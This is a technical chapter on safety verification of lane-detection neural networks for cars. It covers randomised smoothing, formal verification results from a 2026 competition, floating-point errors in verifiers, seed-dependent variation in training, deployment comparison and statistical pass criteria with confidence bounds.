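The second method, randomised smoothing, does not use the network's internals. It replaces the network with an averaged version that returns the network's majority vote over many noisy copies of the image. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) describes the usual procedure for a classifier. The procedure picks the winning class from a small sample of noisy copies, then uses a larger sample to determine how secure that class's majority is.

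If p is a lower confidence bound on the share of noisy copies that give the winning class, and p is above one half, the vote cannot change for any alteration smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula works because a small change to the image only slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies. The old and new clouds largely overlap, so the winning share can fall only by a limited amount. R is an L2 distance, the square root of the sum of all squared changes to the pixel values.

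*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) credits randomized smoothing with the first robustness guarantees for large networks on large images. The guarantee can be wrong with a small probability because it is based on a sample. It also applies only to the averaged network, so a car that uses 160 noisy copies of each image, at 30 images a second, has to run its network 4,800 times a second.

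*Center Smoothing* (2021) extends randomized smoothing to networks with structured outputs. For a single lane point, the smoothed network can return the median position over copies of the image with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. A change of size σ to the image can then move the median no further than the 16th or 84th percentile of the original positions. If both percentiles lie within 0.05 metres of the median, no change of that size moves the lane point by more than 0.05 metres. The developer has to estimate the percentiles from a sample and allow for sampling error.

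### A lane-segmentation network on TuSimple

Bond and Lingg (2022) adapted randomised smoothing to lane detection at General Motors in *Robustness Evaluation and Adversarial Training of an Instance Segmentation Model*. Their network labels each pixel as marking or background and groups the marking pixels into separate lines. They score its output with the Dice overlap, which is twice the area two regions share divided by the sum of their areas. They match each region with its best counterpart and average the results.

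A segmentation almost never stays exactly the same under noise, so Bond and Lingg replace "same class" with "equivalent output". An output is equivalent if its Dice score against the label is more than 90% of the score for the original image. If the original image scores 0.674, an output that scores 0.661 on a noisy copy is equivalent, but one that scores 0.573 is not. They run the network on 160 noisy copies of each test image with σ = 0.1, count the equivalent outputs and calculate R at 95% confidence. If 152 of the 160 are equivalent, p is about 0.91 and R is about 0.135.

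The experiment compared ordinary training with two kinds of adversarial training, using 3,082 training images and 363 test images. The attack in the last two columns can change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

| Training | Dice | Pixel F1 | Dice under attack | Pixel F1 under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Adversarial, with an added penalty for changed outputs | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.48 |

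Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, but here it slightly raised the Dice score. Bond and Lingg suggest that the network was large for so few images, so the altered images served as extra training data. A developer with millions of images might not see the same gain. The limit of 8/255 may also allow smaller changes than it appears to, because the study's pixel values run from −1 to 1. If the limit applies on that scale, it allows four brightness steps instead of the usual eight.

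The smoothing results distinguished between the three networks, so the method is useful for comparing versions. It is very weak as a safety guarantee because it shows only that, for every image within R, at least half of the noisy copies would give an equivalent output. The network's output for the image itself could still change.

R is also very small. Even if all 160 copies are equivalent, p is 0.981 and R is 0.21. This allows a change of less than a fiftieth of one brightness step per value when spread evenly over the 2.76 million values of a 720 × 1,280 colour image. A stray line that covers 1,000 pixels and is 50 steps brighter than the asphalt changes the image by about 100 times R. Running 10,000 copies would raise the largest possible R only to 0.34.

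The equivalence rule is also loose. Suppose the score averages three markings and the background, each at 0.85. If one marking drops to 0.55, the average is 0.775, still 91% of the original. Bond and Lingg's method accepts any similarity measure, so a lane-centring developer could require every lane point to stay within its limit in metres for an output to count as equivalent.

### Haze, camera movement and other meaningful changes

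Proofs for small pixel changes cover little of the variation that weather causes. Uniform haze at level s follows the fog formula from the robustness tests, except that t is 1 − s for every pixel instead of falling with distance. White haze changes a black pixel by 255 × s steps, so a proof at ε = 8/255, which allows 8 steps, covers haze only up to about 3%.

A better approach is to make the haze level, s, the input. The property to prove is then that no lane point moves beyond its limit for any s from 0 to 0.5. Each pixel may change by more than 100 steps, but all pixels change together along a single line, so the verifier only has to split the range of s. The proof covers uniform haze, not real fog. DeepCert, the 2021 tool that the BSI example uses for its haze test, takes this approach for image classifiers and covers haze, blur and contrast.

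The 2026 competition also included proofs about other meaningful changes. In one benchmark, a generator network produces sheared versions of handwritten digits, and six tools settled all 72 cases. In another, a generator draws the car ahead at a given distance, and a second network must estimate that distance correctly. The best tools proved 8 of 21 cases and found counterexamples for 12. Such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, so the developer must also show that those images resemble real ones.

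The provable range can be very small for camera movement. The MetaRoom benchmark moves an indoor camera by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns it by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 cases. A camera used for lane centring could realistically be knocked out of place by a full degree, which is 4,000 times the benchmark's example rotation.

### From perception error to the vehicle

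A perception contract connects the network's errors to the car's behaviour by specifying which outputs the network may return for each true state of the car. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) defines two conditions. The contract is correct if the car stays within a safe set of states whenever the outputs satisfy the contract. The network conforms to the contract if its actual outputs satisfy it.

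In a simplified lane-centring example, the car has 0.95 metres of room on each side, and at each step the controller moves it back by a fifth of the offset it perceives. If the true offset is d and the perceived one is y, the next offset is d − 0.2y. It stays within 0.95 metres if y lies between 5(d − 0.95) and 5(d + 0.95). When the car is in the lane centre, the perceived offset may be wrong by up to 4.75 metres for one step. When the car is 0.9 metres to the right, its perceived position must be no more than 0.25 metres to the left of the centre. The tolerable error therefore depends on where the car is, and a single accuracy limit does not account for this.

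Correctness can be proved because it concerns only the controller and the car's motion. According to Miao and colleagues, earlier researchers proved it for a camera-based lane-keeping system, using a contract built from data, but could check conformance to the contract only by testing.

Miao and colleagues use the contract while the car drives. Another network takes each output of the lane network LaneNet and the object detector YOLO and estimates the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts on the most dangerous of these states, such as the one closest to the lane edge. They prove that this keeps the car safe if the perception conforms to the contract.

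The tests covered 54 simulated scenarios, combining three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. Without correction, the car stayed safe in the nine clear-weather scenarios but left its lane or hit the car ahead in all 45 with fog and rain. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true state lay outside the estimated set.

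On new data, the true state lay inside the set in 91.2% of cases. At 30 images a second, the remaining 8.8% would mean two or three violations every second, so the theorem does not cover even a short drive. The correction still helped in simulation, but the proof does not establish that benefit.

### How large a network can be verified

At the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 cases in the main track with a proof or a counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the image networks.

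| Network | Image size | Proved | Counterexample | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, 138 million weights | 224 × 224 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Small YOLO object detector | 52 × 52 | 66 | 0 | 72 |
| TinyImageNet classifier, 3.6 million weights | 56 × 56 | 139 | 38 | 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with binary weights | 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 | 0 | 36 | 45 |

The VGG-16 result is less impressive than the number of weights suggests, because some of its cases change only one pixel. The YOLO property is also weak, because it requires only that at least one box still matches the same object and does not limit how far the box moves. None of the competition's benchmarks is a lane-detection network, and a 720 × 1,280 colour image has about 340 times as many values as the YOLO images.

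Networks trained for provable robustness are easier to verify but less accurate. One such classifier for 32 × 32 images was right on 57.19% of unaltered images, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove it correct and robust at ε = 8/255 on 35.49% of the images. Across six such networks, 5% of 60,000 proof attempts were still undecided after 1,000 seconds.

### Wrong verdicts and floating-point arithmetic

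A proof can be wrong if the tool that produced it is faulty. In the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one wrong or unsupported result. Vibecheck had none, α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate had 955, partly because of a bug in its handling of counterexamples. These counts don't distinguish invalid counterexamples, which waste engineers' time, from false proofs, which can put an unsafe network on the road.

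False proofs can also go unnoticed. On a benchmark of 200 vision-transformer cases, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT may be right, but the benchmark is unlikely to expose a false proof because its makers removed the cases in which they could find a counterexample. On two other benchmarks, ACT returned ten wrong results.

Rounding is one cause of error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors add in different orders, but many verifiers model arithmetic as exact.

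Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that violated the property being checked on one machine but not on another. They scored the main track twice, counting 62 wrong results when a counterexample had to violate the property exactly and 495 when they accepted more counterexamples by allowing a tolerance of one millionth. Two tools also swapped places in the ranking. Most of the wrong results came from SobolBox, which infers from samples that a property holds. Without SobolBox, the count still rose from 7 to 58.

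For 2026, the organisers fixed the software that checks counterexamples, so a candidate that only nearly qualifies no longer counts against a tool that reports a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the result in borderline cases can still depend on the details of the computation.

Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network, including its rounding. In *NeuroCodeBench* (2023), all six software verifiers tested gave many wrong verdicts. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports large improvements since then. However, half the tools still made a notable number of errors, and the best tool left most of the benchmark unsolved.

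A developer can reduce these risks by proving a slightly stricter limit than required, for instance 1.20 pixels instead of 1.25. The gap between the two limits should exceed the largest deviation measured between the verifier's version of the network and the version on the car's processor. A second, independently written verifier should confirm the results.

### When to require a proof

Proofs are realistic for networks with few inputs. The competition's ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, each have five inputs and 300 neurons. Three tools proved or disproved the property in all 186 cases, with a limit of about two minutes per case. If a car uses a small network to convert lane positions into a steering command, the developer can require a proof over the network's whole input range.

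For the lane-detection network itself, the choice depends on the change:

| Claim | Evidence to require |
|---|---|
| The car stays in its lane if perception errors stay within a stated limit | Proof, using a model of the car and controller |
| The network's errors stay within that limit on real roads | Statistical test |
| Uniform haze or a contrast change, up to a stated level, moves no lane point beyond its limit | Proof for each test image if the network is small enough, otherwise a fine grid of levels |
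| No pixel change up to 8/255 moves a lane point beyond its limit | Attack search, with any successful proofs at smaller ε as a reported figure |
| Fog, worn paint or a stray line does not mislead the network | Test |

Where a proof is possible, the requirement could read: "For each of 598 images sampled at random from the ODD, a verifier shall prove that uniform haze at any level from 0 to 0.3 leaves every lane point within 0.15 metres of its label." If all 598 proofs succeed, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the property holds for more than 99.5% of images in the ODD. The proofs remove the need to search each sampled image for bad haze levels, but generalising from these images to the road is still statistical. The developer also has to run the proofs on the released network, because Le and Cao found that certified robustness can vary widely between networks that differ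 only in their training seed.

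## Reproducibility of training, testing and deployment

Reproducibility is the hardest to define of the five indicators that Radlak and colleagues list for the model requirements. It can mean that a network gives the same output twice for the same image, that a second run of a test gives the same score, that retraining gives an equally good network, or that the network in the car behaves like the one the developer tested. A project can achieve one of these without achieving another, so each needs its own requirement.

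### What each kind protects

| Kind | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Repeatable output | Engineers cannot replay a failure from the road and find its cause |
| Repeatable test | A developer can rerun a failed test until it passes |
| Repeatable training | Evidence about one network does not carry over to its successor |
| Faithful deployment | The test results describe a network that no car uses |

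Repeatable output matters most after an incident. If a car drifts out of its lane and its recorder has kept the camera images, an engineer can run them through the same network and see which lane marking the network misplaced. If the outputs change between runs, the error may not reappear in the replay.

Many robustness tests add random noise or start an attack search from random points, so their scores can vary even if the network's output is repeatable. If a network scores so close to the limit that it passes in 30% of runs, a developer who runs the test three times has a 66% chance of at least one pass. To prevent a network from passing through repeated attempts, the developer should fix the test's random choices in advance and log every run.

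If the developer ships a single network and never changes its weights after testing, repeatable output, repeatable tests and faithful deployment are all fully important. Repeatable training matters less, because the developer tests the network that ships, and other networks that the same training process could have produced are never used in a car.

Repeatable training matters again when the maker sends out an update. In Radlak and colleagues' lane-keeping example, the car sends unfamiliar road scenes to a server, the developer updates the network with them, and the car receives the new version. Repeatable training also matters when a developer reuses evidence from an earlier version. An attack search can take weeks, so a developer may run it on version 6 and ship version 7. This is defensible only if retraining barely changes the search's result.

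### Where the variation comes from

Training starts from random weights, presents the images in random order and alters many of them at random. The seed of a random-number generator determines these choices, so two runs with different seeds produce different networks.

Fixing the random seed is not always enough to make training reproducible. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, notes that the random numbers used in a training run also depend on how the computer schedules parallel work. If two processes prepare images in parallel and the faster one delivers first, the order of the images can differ between runs.

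Arithmetic adds another source, because rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its additions, the same effect that can mislead verifiers. In the 16-bit format common in neural networks, which has no value between 2,048 and 2,050, even small whole numbers show it:

(2,048 + 1) + 1 = 2,048, but 2,048 + (1 + 1) = 2,050

In the first case, each intermediate result of 2,049 rounds back down to 2,048. Graphics processors split long sums into parts and add the parts in an order that can depend on timing, the number of images processed together and the type of processor.

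During training such differences grow, because each update starts from the weights the previous one produced. If a difference of one part in ten million grew by 0.1% with each update, it would be as large as the weight itself after about 16,000 updates. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reviews earlier experiments on this effect. In one, changing a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent produced a substantially different network. In another, hardware and software effects alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9%, but accuracy on individual classes by up to 52.4%. This suggests that a lane-detection network's overall pass rate could stay steady between retrainings while its pass rate in low sun varies widely.

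After training, the weights are fixed but the arithmetic can still vary. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six text-to-image networks. Repeating a run exactly gave identical pictures in every reported check. Generating a picture in a batch instead of alone usually changed it, even with the same text and seed. For one network, none of 100 pictures matched. Switching to another type of graphics processor had about as large an effect as batching on one of the networks. Batching did not affect one network in two number formats, but it visibly changed the pictures in an 8-bit floating-point format.

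A lane-detection developer may well test 64 images at a time on a server, whereas the car processes them one by one on a different chip. The resulting numerical differences should be much smaller than for image generators, which pass their own results back through the network dozens or hundreds of times. In most images, a marking would probably move by a tiny fraction of a pixel. But if one processor calculates a confidence of 0.5001 and another 0.4999, and the threshold is 0.5, only the first detects the marking. A row-wise network can also switch from a marking to a nearby tar seam when the two have almost the same score.

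New software versions can change the order of additions or the way a program resizes images. The network's output usually changes most when engineers convert the network for the car's chip, often by quantisation, which replaces its numbers with 8-bit integers that have only 256 possible values. If the last layer returns a column in an image 1,280 pixels wide, the possible values are 5 pixels apart, and rounding can move a lane point by up to 2.5 pixels. With the example camera, that is 0.10 metres at 40 metres, two thirds of the 0.15-metre limit. If the last layer instead returns an offset of up to 64 pixels to either side of a candidate line, the rounding error is at most 0.01 metres.

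### Ten networks that differ only in seed

Le and Cao measured how much the seed affects certified robustness, the share of test images for which a proof succeeds. They trained ten small networks to recognise handwritten digits and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. Within each group, only the seed differed. They then ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

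The digit networks had an average accuracy of 99.468%, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. Their certified robustness had a standard deviation of up to 28.9 points, and the highest and lowest values differed by 83 points. For the Mars networks, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for certified robustness.

The table gives the results for each size of pixel change. Le and Cao also split the 100 images in half and calculated how well a network's result on one half predicted its result on the other. The column for chance, which is not from their paper, shows the largest spread to expect from ten equally robust networks if their results on each image were independent.

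| Images | Pixel change ε | Mean certified | Standard deviation | Chance alone | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 3.9 | 98.9% |
| Digits | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 5.0 | 98.6% |
| Digits | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 4.2 | 96.6% |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 4.2 | 83.4% |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 4.7 | 41.6% |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 4.9 | 31.1% |
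| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 5.0 | 45.5% |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 5.0 | 57.6% |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 4.9 | 73.3% |

The digit result is solid because the spread is about five times what chance could produce. The Mars result is much weaker, because the spread is only slightly above chance at five of the six levels, and the figure of 11.8 comes from the level where the spread was largest.

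Le and Cao stopped training each network when its test accuracy reached 99.4% for digits or 84% for Mars. This keeps the accuracies close together, so the contrast with certified robustness looks sharper than it would if every network had trained for the same time. Part of the 28.9 points may also reflect the verifier's time limit, because a network can be robust but too hard to verify in five minutes. The experiments used one network design, greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels and no driving data. Le and Cao plan to extend them to autonomous driving.

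Networks with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in a property that the accuracy test does not measure. An engineer therefore can't assume that a retrained lane-detection network is as robust as the old one just because it has the same pass rate.

The spread also makes it hard to tell whether a new training method helps. Le and Cao collected 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness. The largest improvement in each was between 2.04 and 9.85 points, and none of the papers gave a confidence interval. If retraining with another seed can change the result by more than the reported improvement, comparing one network per method is very weak evidence that either method is better.

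### Picking the best seed

Le and Cao argue against training ten networks and shipping the best one, even though the proof applies only to the shipped network. First, this treats the seed as a setting to tune after looking at the test results, which is unsound. Second, a large gain from changing only the seed gives little confidence that the network has learned the structure of the task. Third, the advantage may disappear on new images, as the low correlations for Mars suggest.

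The first objection is right. Suppose ten networks all have a true failure rate of 0.5% and fail on different images. In a test of 1,000 images, each should fail about five times. There is a 74% probability that the best of the ten will fail at most twice by chance, and the developer would then report a failure rate of 0.2% or less. But the error comes from using the same images to choose the network and to prove its quality. The final result is valid if the developer chooses the network on one set of images and tests it on another.

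The evidence for the last objection is weaker than Le and Cao suggest. Each half contains only 50 images, so sampling noise hides small differences between networks, and low correlations are expected where the networks differ by little more than chance. Where the Mars networks differed most, the correlation rose to 73.3%, and for digits it was never below 96.6%. Large differences between seeds therefore did carry over to new images from the same source. Neither dataset can show whether they would carry over to new roads, which are a harder test.

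### A hundred networks per design

Coakley and Gundersen provide much better data on accuracy. They ran 186 experiments with 100 seeds each, or 18,600 training runs, on image classifiers and on networks that forecast time series such as road traffic. Everything except the seed stayed the same. Some of the results for image classifiers, in percentage points except for the mean, were:

| Network and images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Best minus worst |
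|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, small photos, 10 classes | 91.19% | 0.22 | 1.18 |
| ResNet56, same photos | 92.05% | 0.61 | 3.19 |
| ResNet110, same photos | 93.56% | 0.17 | 1.03 |
| ResNet18, flowers | 83.45% | 0.97 | 4.71 |
| ResNet101, flowers | 81.00% | 1.78 | 9.02 |
| ViT-S, flowers, pretrained | 99.52% | 0.18 | 0.88 |

Neither a network's size nor its average accuracy reliably predicted how much an image classifier's accuracy varied between training runs. ResNet56 varied about three times as much as either the smaller ResNet20 or the larger ResNet110. Longer training usually reduced the variation. For ResNet20, the gap between the best and worst network shrank from 11.04 points after 10 passes through the training images to 1.54 after 100. Networks that started from pretrained weights also varied less in most of the comparisons, which is encouraging because lane-detection networks often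 start that way.

The last row of the table is the closest to a safety requirement. The pretrained network averaged 99.52% accuracy, just above the 99.5% used as an example for lane detection. But the best and worst of the 100 networks were 0.88 points apart, so the worst cannot have scored above 99.12%. Its failure rate was therefore at least 0.88%, almost twice the average of 0.48%. A single training run would not show the developer how much the results can vary.

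Bad training runs are rare enough to miss. Among image classifiers trained from random weights, about one run in 100 was a low outlier, meaning that it fell more than 1.5 times the interquartile range below the lower quartile. Forecasting networks had almost three times as many. For one small forecasting network, the typical error was 0.428 with a standard deviation of 0.006, but the best and worst runs were 0.061 apart. One bad run among 100 otherwise nearly identical runs would produce similar figures.

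Neither study covers lane or object detectors, so a lane-detection developer has to measure the spread. It could easily exceed the differences between published networks. The two highest CULane F1 scores, those of *GFSR* and *DiffusionLane*, differ by only 0.14 points. Coakley and Gundersen cite a case of two language-processing systems with reported F1 scores of 90.94% and 91.21%. When other researchers retrained both with many seeds, the system with the lower reported score performed better.

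### The ten LaneNet networks

Radlak and colleagues' example for the software verification specification states that "the 10 independent LaneNet models shall be tested" to evaluate reproducibility. LaneNet is a lane-detection network that labels pixels. The verification report must then confirm that the training is reproducible. The example does not specify what makes the networks independent or what result would confirm reproducibility. In a note, Radlak and colleagues add that the numbers are arbitrary and that a real project should derive them from statistical significance.

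Suppose "independent" means that each network is trained with a different seed, and reproducibility means that all ten meet the accuracy requirement. If a share q of all possible retrainings would pass, the probability that all ten pass is q¹⁰, which falls to 5% at q = 0.74. Ten passes therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that at least 74% of retrainings would pass, so up to about one in four could still fail.

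| Networks trained, all passing | Share of retrainings that would pass, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | At least 74% |
| 29 | At least 90% |
| 59 | At least 95% |
| 299 | At least 99% |

A plan that allows one failure needs 93 networks to show 95%. If each training run takes two days on one machine, 59 runs take almost four months. This is practical for a car maker for a major release, but not for every experiment.

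The developer can get more out of ten networks by using their scores instead of only counting passes. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of retrainings would pass when

mean − 2.91 × standard deviation ≥ required pass rate

For ten networks, the factor is 2.91. If their mean is 99.80% and their standard deviation is 0.05 percentage points, the mean minus 2.91 standard deviations is 99.65%, which meets a 99.5% requirement. With a standard deviation of 0.12 percentage points, the result is 99.45%, which fails the requirement even though all ten networks would probably have passed individually.

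The formula's weak point is its assumption that results are normally distributed. Coakley and Gundersen found significant departures from normality in 12 of 28 experiments with image classifiers, where most departures were mild, and in 59 of 94 with forecasting networks. The formula also cannot account for a rare bad run that is absent from the sample. If one retraining in 100 goes badly wrong, a sample of ten networks has a 90% chance of containing no bad run, and a sample of 59 still has a 55% chance. Every retrained network that goes into a car therefore needs the complete test, however small the spread was before.

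A developer who ships one frozen network gains little from proving that 95% of networks trained the same way would pass. Training ten networks is more useful for finding out which properties vary between training runs. If their pass rates agree in dry daylight but range from 97% to 99.8% in low sun, the engineers know that they must test the shipped network thoroughly in low sun, and that the training data probably contain too few low-sun images.

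### Exact repetition or measured spread

Some engineers hold that a training run should be repeatable to the last bit, like the compilation of ordinary software. Hatta argues for this in a discussion of open-source licensing, because if anyone can rebuild a network from its stated data, code and settings and get identical weights, nobody has to trust the supplier's account of where it came from. Hatta cites a 2022 study that exactly reproduced seven deep-learning models, one of them commercial, by recording and replaying random choices and replacing operations whose results vary between runs. The Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre, has called the irreproducibility of machine learning a myth that careful engineering can dispel.

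PyTorch is a widely used training framework, but according to Hatta its developers do not generally guarantee identical results across framework versions or types of processor. A developer who has to rebuild a network after eight years, when the original graphics processors are no longer on sale, may therefore be unable to reproduce it exactly. Making results repeatable can also slow processing. Software that makes a language model's output independent of batch size initially reduced the number of requests the model could process by about 61.5%, and a later version reduced it by about 34%. A car avoids most of this slowdown because it always processes the same number of images on the same chip.

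Coakley and Gundersen, by contrast, argue that researchers should try to reproduce the distribution of results over many runs rather than a single score. Repeating a run with the same seed gives the same network with the same accuracy, even if that accuracy was lucky, so it doesn't show how dependable the training method is.

Their own experiment shows that the two approaches work together. To ensure that only the seed, and not the hardware, caused the measured differences, they first made training exactly repeatable. They restricted the software to operations that add numbers in a fixed order, disabled automatic selection of the fastest algorithm, gave all random-number generators the same seed, and ran everything in the same packaged software environment. They also checked that different computers gave the same accuracy after one pass through the data with the same seed.

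In a safety case, exact repetition of training supports the claim that the shipped network came from the recorded data and code. It would expose an unrecorded change to the training images, but not a poisoned image that was already in the recorded data. The measured spread across repeated runs supports claims about future versions. Where exact repetition is not feasible, Hatta proposes a "reproducibility budget", which states the numerical tolerance a rebuilt network must meet and the statistical test it must pass. This compromise suits lane detection well because a car maker can express the tolerance in metres on the road.

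### What aviation guidance asks for

Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA, has published more detailed guidance on this than the car industry's standards contain. It does not apply to cars, but an assessor can use it as a checklist. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, which AIN's *EASA Provides More Guidance AI Aviation* (2024) reported in March 2024, covers all four kinds of reproducibility to some degree:

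- For training, the applicant should provide evidence that the process is reproducible and analyse its stability, including the effects of random initial weights and of changes to the training data.
- For data, each operation that turns source data into training images should be reproducible.
- For deployment, the applicant should state tolerances for comparing the trained network with the one on the target hardware, and assess the effect of every conversion step.
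- For records, the applicant should keep the datasets and the tools that transformed them under version control.

The guidance doesn't require identical weights, or specify how many training runs to do or how much spread between them is acceptable. It suggests estimating variance by training on different subsets of the data. This is a useful addition to changing the seed because it also shows how much the network depends on particular recordings. But for the selected model, the guidance defines variance by the error on the training data. A large network can learn its training images almost perfectly with any seed, so this figure could be close to zero while results on new roads vary widely. A lane-detection developer should measure the spread on images that the networks have not seen.

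EASA's rules are still developing. The comment period for a proposed Issue 03, which adds further AI techniques and more advanced automation, closed on 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026). In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on a separate proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI (AIN, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, 2025).

### Comparing the trained and the deployed network

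Radlak and colleagues call for back-to-back testing, in which engineers run the training version and the car's version of the network on the same images and compare the outputs. In their example, the training program uses Python and the car's program uses C++, so the code that prepares the images is written twice. If the two programs place pixel centres differently when they rescale an image, everything can shift by half a pixel, or 0.02 metres at 40 metres.

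Comparing overall scores is not enough. Suppose that both versions process 10,000 images:

| | Car's version passes | Car's version fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Training version passes** | 9,940 | 20 |
| **Training version fails** | 20 | 20 |

The training version and the car's version each fail on 40 images, so both have a pass rate of 99.6%. But the car's version fails on 20 images that the training version handled correctly. If these are consecutive images from one tunnel exit, the failure lasts 0.67 seconds at 30 images a second, more than twice the 0.3 seconds allowed. Engineers should therefore compare the outputs image by image. They should check the direction of the deviations as well as their size, because a constant shift to one side moves the car.

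When the versions give different results, engineers can find the cause by comparing them stage by stage: the prepared image, the output before quantisation, and the output after it. If the prepared images already differ, the fault lies in the camera software, not the network.

The safest course is to run the accuracy test on the car's own processor. Under EASA's guidance, the applicant does not have to analyse differences between the training and target platforms if the complete verification takes place on the target hardware. This isn't practical for every test, because gradient-based attack searches and formal proofs usually need the training version, whose internal calculations the tools can access. For those tests, the developer has to allow for the difference between the versions. If the two never differ by more than 0.02 metres, a result within 0.13 metres on the training version implies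 one within 0.15 metres on the car's version, but only for images on which the 0.02-metre limit holds. Attacked images are unusual, so the developer should replay the worst ones on the car's processor.

### Sample requirements

The following requirements continue the motorway example, with illustrative values.

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Records | For every released network, the developer shall keep the weights, images, labels, code, settings, seeds, software versions and processor types, with a checksum for each file. |
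| Repeatable output | On the car's processor, ten runs over the same 10,000 images shall give identical outputs, with the car's other programs running. |
| Repeatable test | Two complete runs of the accuracy test shall give the same list of failed images. The developer shall log every run, including failed and aborted ones. |
| Rebuilding | Using only the records, a second team shall rebuild the network. The weights shall be identical or, on other hardware, the pass rate shall be within 0.1 points of the original. |
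| Spread | The developer shall train ten networks that differ only in seed and report the mean, standard deviation and worst result for each condition in the ODD. |
| Choice of network | The developer shall choose the network to release without using any image from the final test. |
| Deployment | On every test image, each lane point from the car's version shall lie within 0.02 m of the same point from the training version. A marking that only one version finds counts as a deviation. |
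| Final test | The car's version shall itself meet the accuracy requirements. |

The deployment requirement allows no exceptions, but a few images will probably break it because a confidence score lies close to the threshold. The developer should examine each of these images and can accept the deviation if the car's version still meets the accuracy limit on that image. The developer should base the rebuilding tolerance on the measured spread. If the ten networks have a standard deviation of 0.12 points, a correct rebuild on other hardware could easily miss a tolerance of 0.1, so the developer should widen the tolerance or reduce the spread.

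If the maker plans to retrain the network regularly, the spread requirement should become a pass criterion, checked either with 59 networks or by calculation from the mean and standard deviation. Each update still has to pass the final test before it is installed in a car.

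## Deciding whether the network passes

A test measures performance only on the test set, but the requirement covers every image the car's camera could take within the ODD. Suppose a network fails on 4 of 1,000 independent test images. Its measured pass rate is 99.6%, above a required minimum of 99.5%. But a network with a true failure rate of 0.9% would fail on 4 or fewer images about one time in twenty, so the test cannot rule out a failure rate almost twice the permitted 0.5%.

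The verdict should therefore depend on the lower confidence bound. At 95% confidence, this is the lowest true pass rate at which a result this good would still occur at least 5% of the time. In the example, the bound is 99.1%, so the network has not passed.

### How many detections a verdict needs

Showing precision above 0.995 at 95% confidence takes 598 independent detections without an error, the same as the number of images needed to show a failure rate below 0.5%. Each error raises the number required. The last column shows how likely a good network, with a true error rate of 0.1%, is to pass.

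| Errors allowed | Detections needed (rounded) | Chance that the good network passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 598 | 55% |
| 1 | 950 | 76% |
| 2 | 1,260 | 87% |
| 5 | 2,100 | 98% |

A developer who plans for the minimum of 598 detections would reject this network almost half the time, even though it is five times better than required. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) sets the sample size so that a sufficiently good component has at least an 80% chance of passing. In the table, reaching that chance takes about 1,260 detections.

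The bound also depends on the formula used to compute it. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compared several formulas on simulated data and found the textbook one, the Wald interval, among the least accurate. For a recall of 0.88 on 30 cases, the Wald interval runs from 0.763 to 0.996, while the more reliable Wilson interval runs from 0.719 to 0.955. If the network makes no errors, the Wald interval is a single point at 100%, however small the test. The Clopper–Pearson interval is the safest choice for a safety requirement because its true confidence level is never below the stated one. The bounds in this chapter use it or a close approximation.

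When a test set is small, a low measured miss rate can still have a high upper confidence bound. Salay and colleagues measured how often a detector missed the car ahead, and found a rate of 4.5% in crowded scenes and 5.2% in ordinary ones. But they had only 67 crowded frames against 1,479 ordinary ones, so the upper bound at 99% confidence was 11.0% for crowded scenes and 6.7% for ordinary ones, and the safety case has to use the 11.0%.

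### Rates too low to test directly

For a failure rate per hour, T hours without a failure show that the rate is below 3/T at 95% confidence. Demonstrating the York case study's perception budget of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour would take about 6 × 10⁸ failure-free hours, or 73 years for a fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night.

Werling and colleagues call it the "approval trap" when a developer builds the car first and then tries to prove its safety by driving. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) estimates that direct statistical evidence on fatal accidents would cost between 10¹² and 5 × 10¹⁷ euros.

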